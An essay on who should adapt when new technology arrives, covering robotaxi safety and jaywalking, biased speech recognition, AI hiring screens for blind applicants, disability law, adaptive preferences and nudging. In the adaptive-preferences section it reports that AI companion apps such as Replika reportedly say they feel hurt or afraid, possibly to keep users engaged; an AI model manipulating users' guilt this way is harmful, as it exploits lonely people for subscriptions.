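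The advice on the cards was sensible for anyone who wanted to survive that week, but it left out why conditions had changed. Drivers had brought in the danger, and the campaign presented it as a natural condition that everyone had to adapt to. This history doesn't prove that crossing rules are unjust, and the Cincinnati voters did get a say. But it gives us reason to be suspicious when the people who profit from a new machine tell everyone else that times have changed. According to Streetsblog USA's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame “Jaywalkers”*, after Herzberg's death an association of state highway safety offices suggested that new outreach "or even enforcement efforts" aimed at pedestrians might be necessary, in a report sponsored by an insurance company.

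### What robotaxis can do now

The cars have since improved a great deal. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian and 9 that injured a cyclist, regardless of fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in 93 and 65 such crashes, respectively, so its cars had 93% and 86% fewer.

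These are the company's own figures, but it has to report its crashes to the federal regulator and publishes a list so others can repeat the analysis. The estimate for human drivers is less certain, because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo corrects for this with a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which may not be right for every city. Without that correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would drop from 93 to about 63, still nine times as many as Waymo had. Another limit is that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Crash counts also leave out near misses. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, as well as disruption to emergency services.

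More than half of Waymo's miles were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Since 2023, California law has generally stopped police from ticketing people for jaywalking unless there is an immediate danger of a collision. Waymo therefore achieved much of this record among pedestrians who had less legal reason to use crosswalks than when Ng made the request. If another company's cars can't cope with jaywalkers, that company now has to explain why Waymo's cars mostly can.

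Some requests remain, but they mainly concern other people. Maxwell writes that city agencies, regulators and emergency responders are still struggling with the problems robotaxis cause. In 2018, Arizona ordered developers and state agencies to teach police and other responders how to deal with driverless cars. Training responders is easier to defend than retraining pedestrians, since firefighters already train for new kinds of vehicle and are few enough to teach properly. Somebody still has to pay for the training hours, and the company seems the obvious candidate.

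The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball predicted that pedestrians will take advantage of cautious cars, which is almost the opposite of Ng's problem. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* explains the argument as a game of chicken. A pedestrian who steps into the road today risks that the driver won't notice or won't stop. If cars always stop, that risk disappears, so people will cross whenever they like and traffic will slow down. Millard-Ball saw three possible outcomes. Pedestrians might take over city centres. People might go on driving themselves, because pedestrians can't be sure a human driver will stop. Or cities might respond with fences, fines and rules that make pedestrians liable for crashes.

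Waymo reported early signs of this behaviour, including people who repeatedly stepped in front of its cars for fun. Pedestrians haven't stopped the service from growing, though, and by the summer of 2026 it was open to the public in more than ten cities. This isn't yet a fair test of the prediction, because most cars still have human drivers, so stepping out in the expectation that the next car will stop is a serious risk.

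If Millard-Ball is right, cities will be tempted to bring back strict jaywalking rules to save passengers time, which is a weaker reason than protecting pedestrians' lives. It seems fair to ask a prankster to stop blocking a robotaxi, just as it would be with a bus. But someone who crosses mid-block and delays a passenger by five seconds may have saved a minute's walk, and it isn't clear why the passenger's time should count for more.

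### Four rules for placing the burden

The street cases suggest several rules for deciding who should adjust. The best known comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This usually means giving the burden to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The rule is attractive because it avoids waste. If a cyclist can prevent a death with a cheap beacon and a carmaker would have to spend a fortune to prevent the same death, making the carmaker pay leaves less money for preventing other deaths.

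To illustrate the rule, suppose a city has 50,000 cyclists and a beacon would cost each of them £20 a year. The alternative is to fit better sensors to every robotaxi. Either measure would prevent the same crashes, which would otherwise cost £3 million a year.

| Invented situation | Yearly cost with beacons | Yearly cost with sensors | Who should act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 robotaxis, sensors at £800 each | £1.0 million | £1.6 million | Cyclists |
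| Sensors fall to £300 each | £1.0 million | £0.6 million | Companies |
| The fleet doubles to 4,000 | £1.0 million | £1.2 million | Cyclists |
| One beacon in ten is flat or at home | £1.3 million | £1.2 million | Companies |

The last row adds £300,000 for crashes that the missing beacons would have prevented. The third row is the strangest, because cyclists become obliged to carry beacons when the companies put more cars on the road, even though the cyclists have not changed what they do. A company could therefore shift the burden onto other people by growing.

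The sum also treats every pound alike, though £20 matters more to a teenager with a paper round than to a robotaxi company. It leaves out the value of being able to leave the house without a device, and the loss of privacy if the beacon lets somebody track its owner. It also doesn't settle who should pay. If beacons were the cheapest solution, the companies could buy one for every cyclist in the city. The cyclists would still have to charge and carry them, but they would no longer be subsidising someone else's taxi ride. Calabresi himself held that any system of accident law must deliver justice as well as reduce costs.

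Another rule gives the burden to whoever creates the risk. This was roughly the view of the American judges who told drivers that the streets didn't belong to them. It fits the street well because a two-tonne car can hurt people far more easily than a pedestrian can. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that harm takes two parties. By that reasoning, one could just as well say that the pedestrian creates the risk by being in the road. To answer Coase, we need some prior view of who is entitled to be there, and Norton's history shows that an industry can change that view. But the two parties still aren't equal, because pedestrians could cross anywhere safely if there were no cars, while cars would still crash into each other if there were no pedestrians.

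We might instead give the burden to whoever benefits. Brooks's complaint that pedestrians aren't customers rests on this idea, which explains why it was reasonable to ask people to learn Graffiti. But pedestrians may benefit from robotaxis more than anyone. If Waymo's estimates are right, its cars have prevented 87 crashes that would have injured a pedestrian. A company could argue that pedestrians owe it a little cooperation. I don't think they do, because people don't owe anything for being exposed to less of a danger that others created, just as neighbours don't owe a factory for cutting its smoke by 90%.

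Finally, we could keep the burden away from those least able to bear it. Children can't be trusted to use crosswalks, some old people can't cross before the light changes, and Herzberg was probably in no state to judge the speed of a car. This rule identifies who shouldn't have to act but leaves open who should. Exemptions alone don't satisfy it. If a city required beacons for everyone except children and people who can't afford them, cars would still have to detect anyone without a beacon, because they couldn't distinguish exempt people from others. Everyone else's safety would then no longer depend on carrying a beacon, though one would still be useful.

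That is the strongest argument against relying on beacons, and it doesn't depend on what sensors cost. It also suggests how the rules fit together. The party that introduces the risk should be responsible for dealing with it and should pay. Comparing costs is a good way to choose the method, as long as nobody's safety depends on something they can't do. Who benefits matters mostly when people have chosen to use the machine.

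Brooks suggests separating driverless vehicles from people if no method makes them safe enough together. Driverless train systems mostly keep passengers off the tracks with glass walls or have staff watching, and Brooks expected cities to confine driverless cars to certain areas rather than accept poor safety around people. A company that can't make its cars safe around ordinary pedestrians can keep them off ordinary streets.

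### Changing one's accent to be understood

Speech recognition raises the same question with less physical danger. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The systems made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when people from both groups said identical phrases, so the systems had trouble with pronunciation rather than unusual words or grammar.

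A customer whose chatbot ignores long messages can write shorter ones, but a speaker whose pronunciation causes speech recognition errors can't fix them by choosing different words and has to talk differently. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found that Black Americans in their study did this to get better results. The errors also made them think about their race and where they came from, and left them feeling that the technology wasn't made for them.

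In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023), 108 Black and white participants used a voice assistant that made either many errors or few. Black participants in the high-error group were more self-conscious and reported lower self-esteem than those in the low-error group, while white participants showed no such pattern. The same mistake can therefore harm one person more than another, perhaps because it resembles earlier experiences of being told to speak properly.

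The companies have replaced the systems behind the 2020 error rates, and newer ones generally make fewer mistakes. But a lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap between groups. If a system got 4 words in 100 wrong for one group and 8 for another (invented figures), both groups would be much better off than in 2020, but one would still have to repeat itself about twice as often. To find out whether some customers have to adapt more than others, companies would have to test each group separately.

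Changing your accent for a speech system is different from learning Graffiti. Everyone had to learn the same new strokes, and nobody's handwriting was closer to the Graffiti alphabet because of where they grew up. When a speech system works well for only one accent, people with that accent can talk as they normally do, while others have to change how they speak. We can add a fifth condition to the four that Graffiti met, which is that the effort shouldn't fall mainly on one group because the designers built the system around another.

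The rules for assigning the burden mostly agree that the company should carry it here. The company can collect more varied recordings and retrain its system once, whereas millions of speakers would have to adjust every time they used it. The company also chose which voices to train on. Some languages or speech conditions may be so rare that good data are very expensive to collect. Asking those users to speak more slowly or clearly seems acceptable for a while, especially if they can type instead, but rarity can't justify asking the same of tens of millions of Americans.

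### Job seekers who can't see what the software sees

A job applicant has more to lose than someone talking to a voice assistant and usually knows less about what the machine requires. For *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people in 2024 about looking for work when employers use AI to screen applications.

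Many participants had learned to write for the software. One pasted job descriptions into a word-cloud generator, which shows how often each word appears, and used the most common words in her cover letter. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for. They learned these methods mostly from friends and other blind people, and found this more useful than official careers advice. But people without contacts like these missed out, and one participant didn't know anyone who talked about using LinkedIn for job hunting.

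Sighted and blind applicants both fill their CVs with keywords, but blind applicants may also have to satisfy standards they can't perceive. Participants believed that the software judged layout and formatting, and one said she was probably missing jobs because of it. AI writing tools didn't always help. When one participant tried LinkedIn's tool for writing profiles, its drafts kept listing programming languages she didn't know, such as Java. Another participant refused to use AI at all, hoping to set an example. This participant also worried that software would reject everyone who answered that they don't drive, when a person reading the application might have called them for an interview anyway.

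The interviews covered a small group, and the participants couldn't see inside the systems, so some of the filters they described may not exist or may work differently. But this uncertainty is part of the burden. Graffiti came with a chart of every letter, whereas these applicants had to guess how the software would screen them and then adapt to their guess. They can't tell from a rejection whether they guessed wrong or weren't the best candidate.

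### What disability law requires

Many countries already have laws on who should adjust first when a person is disabled. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires employers with at least 15 staff to make reasonable accommodations for qualified applicants and employees whose limitations they know about. Someone is qualified if they can do the essential parts of the job, with or without the accommodation. An employer can refuse only by showing undue hardship, defined as significant difficulty or expense given the employer's size and resources. A bank may therefore have to make a change that a family bakery could refuse.

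The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) has a similar rule. It defines reasonable accommodation as necessary and appropriate adjustments that don't impose "a disproportionate or undue burden", and counts refusing to make them as discrimination. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

In hiring, an accommodation might be a longer time limit on an online form, a plain-text application in place of one that a screen reader can't handle, or a CV review by a member of staff instead of software. Whether everyone should be able to insist on a human is a separate question. The employer may usually choose the cheaper of two options that both work, but comparing costs comes only after it has a legal duty to act.

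In *Vande Zande v. Wisconsin* (1995), an American appeals court ruled that an employer did not have to lower the sink in an office kitchenette for Lori Vande Zande, a state employee who used a wheelchair, partly because she could use a bathroom sink nearby. Lowering the sink on her floor would have cost only about $150, and critics can fairly say that the court overlooked what it is like to be the only person who has to wash a cup in the bathroom. The case shows that a duty to adjust can still leave some of the adapting to the disabled person.

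The duty has a more serious weakness when software does the first round of selection. Employers have to accommodate limitations they know about, so applicants normally have to ask. One participant in the study by Imteyaz and colleagues said an algorithm may filter you out "before you could even get to a human." Applicants can't request a change to a test they don't know they are taking, and asking means disclosing a disability to an employer who hasn't yet offered an interview.

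The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are related to the job and necessary for the business, whether or not anyone has asked for an accommodation. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has a separate duty of accessibility, which requires countries to remove barriers before any particular disabled person encounters them. For AI hiring tools, this duty seems more useful than individual accommodation, because an employer that tests its software with screen readers before using it spares later applicants from having to ask.

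Disability law doesn't directly protect jaywalkers or people with unfamiliar accents, but its way of dividing the burden could still work for them. The institution would have to adjust first, and could ask people to change only after proving that adjusting would cost too much. An employer may need to hire someone this month with the money it has, so it makes sense to excuse it from ruinous expense. But a company launching a new product can usually wait until it can afford to make the product work for the people it will affect.

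## If people come to like the new arrangement, does that make it legitimate?

A company or council that makes the wrong people adapt may later find that they don't mind. If a shop replaces its phone line with a chatbot, customers might say a year later that they prefer the chatbot, and the shop will probably take this as proof that it did nothing wrong. The shop may be right, because people often dislike a change at first and then come to like it for good reasons. But people can also come to like something because the alternatives are out of reach. Philosophers call a preference that forms or changes this way adaptive.

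In an invented example, Joan is 71 and widowed, and twice a week she goes to a lunch club that her local council runs. The council closes the club to save money. After some lonely months, Joan downloads an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend, and soon talks to it most evenings. A year later, the council surveys the club's former members, and Joan ticks a box saying she prefers her companion to people. Can the council count her answer in favour of the closure?

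### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster set out the idea of adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable in which a fox finds that he can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. The fox changes his mind because the grapes are out of reach, but he believes the reason is their taste. Elster thought that a change like this, which the fox doesn't notice, makes him less rational and less autonomous.

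Elster contrasted it with character planning, in which someone recognizes that an option has gone and deliberately adjusts their wants to what is left. A fox who did this would admit that the grapes were too high and try to acquire a taste for blackberries. Both foxes change because of something they can't have, and both end up content, so it isn't obvious why only one of them has a problem. Elster noted that the fox with sour grapes typically belittles what he can't have, whereas a character planner learns to appreciate what is available. He also noted that sour grapes tends to change people's wants more than necessary. When the council closed Joan's lunch club, she could still talk to her sister. If she has also stopped answering her sister's calls, she has given up more than the closure took away.

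These signs don't explain what is wrong with sour grapes, and Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argued that Elster never explained it either. Elster described autonomy only as whatever remains after we remove the faulty ways of forming preferences, without saying what makes them faulty. It can't just be that they are unconscious, since nobody decides to feel hungry. Meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, don't settle the question either. Colburn discusses a woman who was brought up to obey her husband. She hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't hate it, but her meta-preference for obedience may itself be a response to having few other options.

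Colburn's own answer is that sour grapes depends on covert influence, meaning influence that can explain someone's preference only as long as they don't know about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting some. They think they want it because it's nice. If someone tells them about the frames, they will either find their own reasons for wanting ice cream or disown the craving, and in both cases the frames no longer explain a sincere preference. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises he thinks so only because he can't reach them. The fox who took up blackberries knew his reason all along, so the influence on him wasn't covert.

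We could therefore try telling Joan that she may prefer the companion only because the club closed. If she readily agrees that this is why she started, and says she decided to make the best of it, she has done some character planning. If she insists that she never enjoyed the club, though she used to arrive half an hour early, she sounds more like the first fox.

The companion might also be influencing Joan. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes how users of Replika, a companion app, feel guilty about deleting or neglecting their companions, some of which reportedly say they feel hurt or afraid. One possible cause is that companies train these systems to keep people engaged. If Joan logs in every night because her companion sounds lonely, and it sounds lonely because that keeps people subscribed, we could ask whether she would carry on if the app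 told her why it sounds that way.

She might. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew perfectly well that the companion was a program and still worried about what would happen to it if the conversations stopped. Nothing was covert here, so Colburn's account doesn't show that anything was wrong with it, though a company that profits from this kind of worry is hardly blameless. (The debate over nudging deals with influences that work even when people can see them.)

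Colburn's account is also a test of Joan's preference, not of what the council did. He gives the example of a woman who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. Colburn counts this as character planning, but adds in a footnote that something may still be wrong with her situation. Likewise, the council may have treated Joan badly even if she adjusted to the closure with full self-knowledge.

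### Contentment among people who have very little

The economist Amartya Sen was more interested in people's situation than in how they felt about it. In a 1944 survey in India, after the Bengal famine, nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although the widows were more often malnourished. A government that sent doctors wherever people complained would have sent them to the men. Sen wrote that people who are hungry and ill can still be happy if they have learned to "take pleasure in small mercies."

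The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes a similar pattern among working women in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001). One of them, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala. Women at the kiln did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought this was simply how things were.

Nussbaum judges adaptation by what people have stopped wanting. Unlike Elster, she doesn't think it matters much whether they notice that they are adapting, since plenty of adults have quietly given up a childhood plan to become a great opera singer and most are better off for it. Her list of central capabilities, the real opportunities that any decent human life needs, includes good health, safety from violence and emotional attachments. If people are used to going without one of these and say they don't want it, she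 doesn't treat that as a reason to take it off the list, though she does give weight to the wishes of people who are used to having it and want to keep it.

Joan's contentment would therefore not show that she can do without the chance of human company. She wouldn't have to attend a lunch club, since Nussbaum's list is about what people are able to do. But this argument is hard to refute. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), by the philosopher Jessica Begon, points out that it is circular, because people's preferences help to decide what belongs on the list only if they already value what is on it. Someone who sincerely thought human company overrated would have no say in whether it belongs there.

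There is some evidence that adaptation happens in rich countries too. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of a large group of people born in Britain in 1970. Those who were able to stay in full-time education at sixteen often chose differently depending on how deprived they had been earlier. Robeyns also cites David Clark, whose review of research on poorer countries found only limited support for the idea that deprived people adapt in this way. Worse circumstances alone therefore don't show that Joan's answer is adaptive.

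### Looking at how Joan's life is going

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about international development, drops the link with autonomy altogether. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Khader's 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader thinks people with adaptive preferences usually choose sensibly from bad options. Even the malnourished widows may have been thinking clearly. A woman who gives her food to her children may care more about them than about herself, or expect them to look after her later.

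Khader calls a person's preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, they formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and they might give it up after discussion and some experience of better conditions. She deliberately keeps the idea of flourishing vague so that people from different cultures can agree on it. Joan's preference would be adaptive if she saw nobody for weeks, was getting ill and might change her mind if the club reopened. If she is healthy and her neighbours visit every day, she is probably flourishing well enough, even if the neighbours find her friend odd.

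Robeyns quotes a different wording from later in the same book, where the last condition is that the person wouldn't have formed the preference in better conditions. The two wordings can lead to different conclusions about Joan. Suppose she would never have come to prefer the companion if the club had stayed open, but after a year with it she finds people so tiring that nothing would bring her back. Her preference can still be adaptive under the later wording, but not under the earlier one, because nothing would change it now. The later wording seems better for judging what the council did. Under the earlier one, the more completely people adapted to a loss, the less ground anyone would have to object to it.

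Khader also warns outsiders about three mistakes. The most basic is to treat a choice between poor options as if it showed what someone wants overall, and the council made this mistake with its survey. Joan ranked the companion above the human company she can get, which may now be an hour away by bus, and the survey had no question about the club. Outsiders may also misread a trade-off. For example, Joan might miss the club but like never having to ask her daughter for a lift. Finally, they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living for a failure to flourish.

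The reviewer doubts that Khader needs the term. If someone is reasoning well and the conditions are the problem, we could say that they chose under bad conditions, without referring to their preferences. That would be a more polite way to describe Joan, and it would still hold the council accountable.

### Do companions make people less lonely?

Khader's account depends on how Joan is doing, so the effects of companions on people matter. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The benefit kept appearing over a week of use. Joan may therefore be right when she says that her companion helps.

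*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a longer experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't design as a companion. The researchers randomly assigned them to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people.

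This doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness, because participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. Every participant also had a chatbot, so we can't learn from the experiment how they would have fared without one. Neither study examined people who had lost a place to meet others, the group most relevant to Joan's case.

Even with better data, the answer would depend on what we compare Joan's life with. Knox and colleagues say that a companion harms people if they would have been better off without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Their framework is a set of hypotheses for others to test, but the definition is useful here. Joan is probably better off with her companion than she would be sitting alone, and one that encouraged her to ring her sister might be better still. But judging the closure requires comparing her life now with a year in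 which the club stayed open. The council will naturally prefer the comparison with sitting alone, but she would be alone because the council closed the club.

### In defence of adapting

Some philosophers think this suspicion is a mistake. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational. Most people choose their jobs from those they can get and come to care about the one they have, and we don't usually tell them they are fooling themselves. Bruckner's test is whether people endorse the preference when they reflect on it. If Joan thinks it over and is glad to prefer her companion, she has good reason to act on that preference, whatever caused it.

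It is hard to say how much reflection this takes. A moment's thought seems too little, because people can briefly endorse almost anything. Requiring full knowledge of every alternative would be far too demanding, since nobody chooses a career that way. Joan at least knows what both kinds of company are like, and most people know less than that about the careers they turned down.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, also argues that Colburn never shows what is wrong with preferences that form covertly. In practice their disagreement may matter less than it seems, because it mainly concerns people who never learn about the influence. Colburn accepts that once people learn about a hidden influence, they may have reasons of their own for keeping the preference. Bruckner asks whether they would keep it on reflection. So either philosopher could tell Joan how the closure and the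 app may have influenced her, and then ask her again.

Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) goes further, arguing that the relentless focus on adaptive preferences in philosophy is misguided. Philosophers often treat these preferences as a reason to revise their theories of morality, justice or the good life. Joan's case gives Dorsey's view some support. If the council broke a promise to consult the members, or if her app deceives her, that is wrong whether or not she has got used to it. Once we have listed complaints like these, calling her preference adaptive may add nothing.

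*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, a reply to Dorsey, identifies a fault that such a list would omit. It argues that some people keep the same reason for a preference but change what the words in it mean. For example, Joan may always have said that she wants good company. If she used to mean people who knew her and would notice if she were ill, and now means someone who is free at any hour, she has changed her standard without noticing rather than discovered that the companion is better company. People are allowed to change their standards, so this criticism applies only if she thinks she is still using the old one.

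Even so, Dorsey seems right that adaptation by itself doesn't make an arrangement wrong. The idea is still useful for the narrower purpose of judging how much the former members' happiness proves when the council says they are happy.

### Mistaking difference for deprivation

People have long disbelieved disabled people who say they are happy. Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* cites a growing body of evidence that disabled people rate their welfare as high as other people do, and sometimes higher. Many also refuse cures. This surprises non-disabled people so much that researchers have named it the disability paradox. One explanation is that disabled people have adapted to a tragedy, which lets everyone else keep believing that disability is tragic.

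The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects this explanation and, in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, defends the view that being disabled makes a person different but not, in itself, worse off. Barnes has warned that misusing the idea of adaptive preferences can "simply entrench pre-existing biases." It could easily entrench biases against people with AI companions too. Someone who finds AI companionship pathetic will take every happy user as further proof that users are lonely, and then nothing a user says could count as evidence against it.

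Barnes thinks some preferences are open to doubt. In earlier work she distinguished preferences that come from facts about who a person is, such as their sexuality, from those that come from social wrongs, such as an abused wife's wish to stay with her husband. Suppose Joan has always found groups exhausting and went to the club mainly because her late husband liked it. Her preference for the companion then reflects something about who she is. If she loved groups until the council closed hers, her preference may have more to do with the council's decision.

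Many preferences will be a mixture. Begon thinks it often helps to separate a condition from how society treats people who have it. Many deaf people don't feel they're missing anything by not hearing music, but few say that being shut out of jobs and schools makes their lives better. Joan may likewise enjoy quiet evenings with her companion and still have a complaint about living in a town with nowhere to go.

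### Changing the facts

Joan gives the same survey answer in each of three versions of her story. In the first, the lunch club never closes, and she drifts away from it because she likes her companion more. In the second, the club closes, as before. In the third, she has never had much company because she spent her adult life nursing relatives in a remote house, and the companion is her first real friend.

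| Question about Joan's preference | Club still open | Club closed | Never had much company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it depend on something hidden from her? | Only if the app is hiding something | Yes, if she can't see that the closure changed her mind | Hard to tell, because she never gave anything up |
| Does it go with a bad life in bad conditions? | Her life may be bad, but her conditions aren't | Yes, if she is badly isolated | Yes, if she is badly isolated |
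| Could she have had human company when she formed it? | Yes | No | No |
| Does she endorse it on reflection? | She may | She may | She may, but without much to compare |

If the club is still open, none of these philosophers has much reason to call her preference adaptive, because she could have had either and chose the companion. Her choice might be bad for her, but the council can cite her answer in good faith. The app could still be manipulating her, which would be the company's fault rather than the council's.

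The answers differ most when she has never had company. Colburn would find no sour grapes if she simply likes the companion and has never disparaged the alternatives. Bruckner could accept her preference as rational. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* gives the clearest reason for doubt. It holds that people's rejection of a central capability is evidence that nobody needs it only if they have had a chance to exercise it. This test avoids the circularity in Nussbaum's account because it doesn't require people to value the capability.

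Some teenagers may be in this position, if they turn to an AI companion before they have had a close friend. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate by Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month in 2025. Most of them presumably have friends as well, so we can't infer from this figure how many have nothing to compare a companion with.

Begon's test is less clear about the version in which the club closes. She says that a preference is unreliable only if the person has never experienced the opportunity, and Joan experienced it for years. But in the example that follows, a woman's preference is unreliable if she lacked the opportunity when she formed it, and Joan's club had closed by then. The second reading seems to fit Joan better because, although she remembers the club well enough to judge it, she formed her preference when she could no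 longer act on a different one.

None of this shows that the council owes Joan a lunch club. Begon notes that the fox might be better off with the grapes, but nobody has to provide them. If the town has a choir, a café and a decent bus service, Joan still has plenty of chances to meet people, and the council may have been free to close the lunch club.

### Who may doubt another person's contentment?

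The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. Joan is an adult who has said what she likes, and philosophers are questioning whether she means it. If they can set her answer aside, they could go on to limit her hours with the companion or have someone take her to a weekly social event for her own good.

The objection is right about the outings, but it confuses overriding Joan's preference with doubting that it is good evidence about the closure. We can doubt the evidence and still leave her evenings as they are, without taking the companion away or making her see people. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* observes that even theorists who think some activities are central to a good life rarely want to force people into them. They usually think force would backfire or violate people's autonomy.

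Begon explains how we can doubt someone's answer on one subject and trust it on another. A preference may be a poor guide to what is good for a person or to what people are owed, and it often fails in one of these ways but not the other. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may know what is best for her, given what she has, but her acceptance gives a government no reason to feed widowers first. Joan may well be right that an evening with her companion is better than an evening alone, and the council can believe her without concluding that it was fair to close the club.

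Doubting people's contentment can still seem insulting, even when it is done for a limited purpose. Begon replies that calling a preference adaptive often criticizes the person's circumstances, not their ability to think. She adds that almost everyone has preferences whose real causes they can't see. That is some comfort, but researchers are more likely to ask whether a poor widow has adapted to her life than whether a rich man has adapted to his, although he may have learned to love a job that leaves him no time for his children.

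Anyone who doubts Joan's answer should therefore give a reason other than the answer itself. Fair reasons would be that the club closed before she changed her mind, or that the app makes her feel guilty when she logs off. Her preferring a machine isn't enough. We should also ask what the doubter has to gain. The council saves money if Joan is happy, while a charity that runs lunch clubs may find it easier to raise funds if she isn't.

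Khader proposes that outsiders talk with the people concerned about what a good life involves and what is stopping them from having one, and then decide with them what should change. The reviewer thinks this answers most worries about paternalism, as long as people want to flourish. Khader admits that those who don't are harder cases. For Joan, this approach would replace the tick box with a conversation. She could say that she likes her companion and would also like the club back, whereas the survey treated these as alternatives.

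Such a conversation would have been better before the closure. Legitimacy depends partly on how a change came about, and Joan's contentment a year later doesn't replace asking her at the time. If it did, an organisation could impose anything that people eventually get used to, and the organisations best at getting people used to things would have the most freedom. Her contentment does matter to what happens next. She relies on the companion now, so the council would need a strong reason to take it away, even if it should never have made her need it.

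To test whether its former members prefer their new lives, the council could reopen the club for three months, offer them lifts and then ask again. Three months may not be long enough for people who have lost the habit of company, and some who stay at home may be shy rather than satisfied. But a member who came back for a few lunches and still preferred an AI companion would give the council much better evidence than a ticked box. The council may reply that it can't afford the trial. Lack of money may also have been a good reason for closing the club, but then the council should give that reason rather than cite Joan's preferences.

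## May AI systems steer people towards new habits?

The council in Joan's story closed a lunch club to save money, and the change in what she liked was a side effect. Other organisations change people's habits on purpose. Suppose a home insurer gives its claims staff an AI assistant and wants them to rely on it more. It changes a setting rather than giving an order, so that a finished letter to the customer appears whenever someone opens a claim. Ruth, who has handled claims for fifteen years, can delete the letter with one click and write her own. She usually does so in the first week, but hardly ever by the third month.

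The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would call this setting a nudge. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, a nudge is any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding an option or altering their financial incentives much. The Decision Lab's *Nudge Theory* quotes a further condition, that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid." Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge and banning junk food isn't. If Ruth's manager started asking why she deleted so many letters, the setting would arguably stop being a nudge, because deleting them would no longer be easy.

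Thaler and Sunstein call whoever arranges the options a choice architect. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) uses the term libertarian paternalism for helping people choose better without forcing any outcome on them. It is paternalism because the architect has a view about what is good for people, and libertarian because people can ignore that view.

### Something has to be on the screen

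The best-known defence of nudging is that nobody can avoid it. Thaler (2008) subtitled *Libertarian Paternalism*, a class for the website Edge, "Why it is impossible not to nudge." Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, argues that any government with an office or a website is already nudging, and that the law nudges too, because it has to settle what happens when people do nothing. The same is true of the insurer, since leaving the page blank would steer Ruth towards writing the letter herself.

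Sunstein adds that busy people often welcome a default, the option that applies unless they change it. He also finds it odd that people who distrust governments attack nudges, when bans and mandates don't let people opt out.

The philosopher Philipp Koralus isn't persuaded. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) points out that researchers have to work hard to find wordings that reliably change what people choose, and that some of these effects shrink as people gain experience. So for many choices, there are plenty of neutral ways to ask. Koralus also objects to Sunstein counting things that nobody designed, such as a sunny day or a romantic moon, as choice architecture, and says that by that standard the uncharted Amazon is garden architecture.

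The defence proves that the insurer must pick some opening screen, but not that it may pick the one that makes staff most dependent. Sunstein would probably accept this, since Koralus quotes him as saying that some nudges are unacceptable because of their aims, and that officials owe the public transparency. The question is therefore which aims are acceptable.

### Better off in whose judgement?

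Thaler and Sunstein argue that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves." Sunstein (2017) illustrates this with invented people in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Ted wishes he could stop smoking and finally quits because of the gruesome pictures on the packet. The test works well for both men because they wanted the result before anyone nudged them.

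The test works badly when people would approve of either outcome. By default, Mary gets a cheap health insurance plan with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have liked that just as much. Thomas, who is seriously ill, has an operation because his doctor emphasizes what he could lose without it. If the doctor had emphasized what he could lose by having it, he would have declined and approved of that instead. Both nudges in each pair pass the test, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

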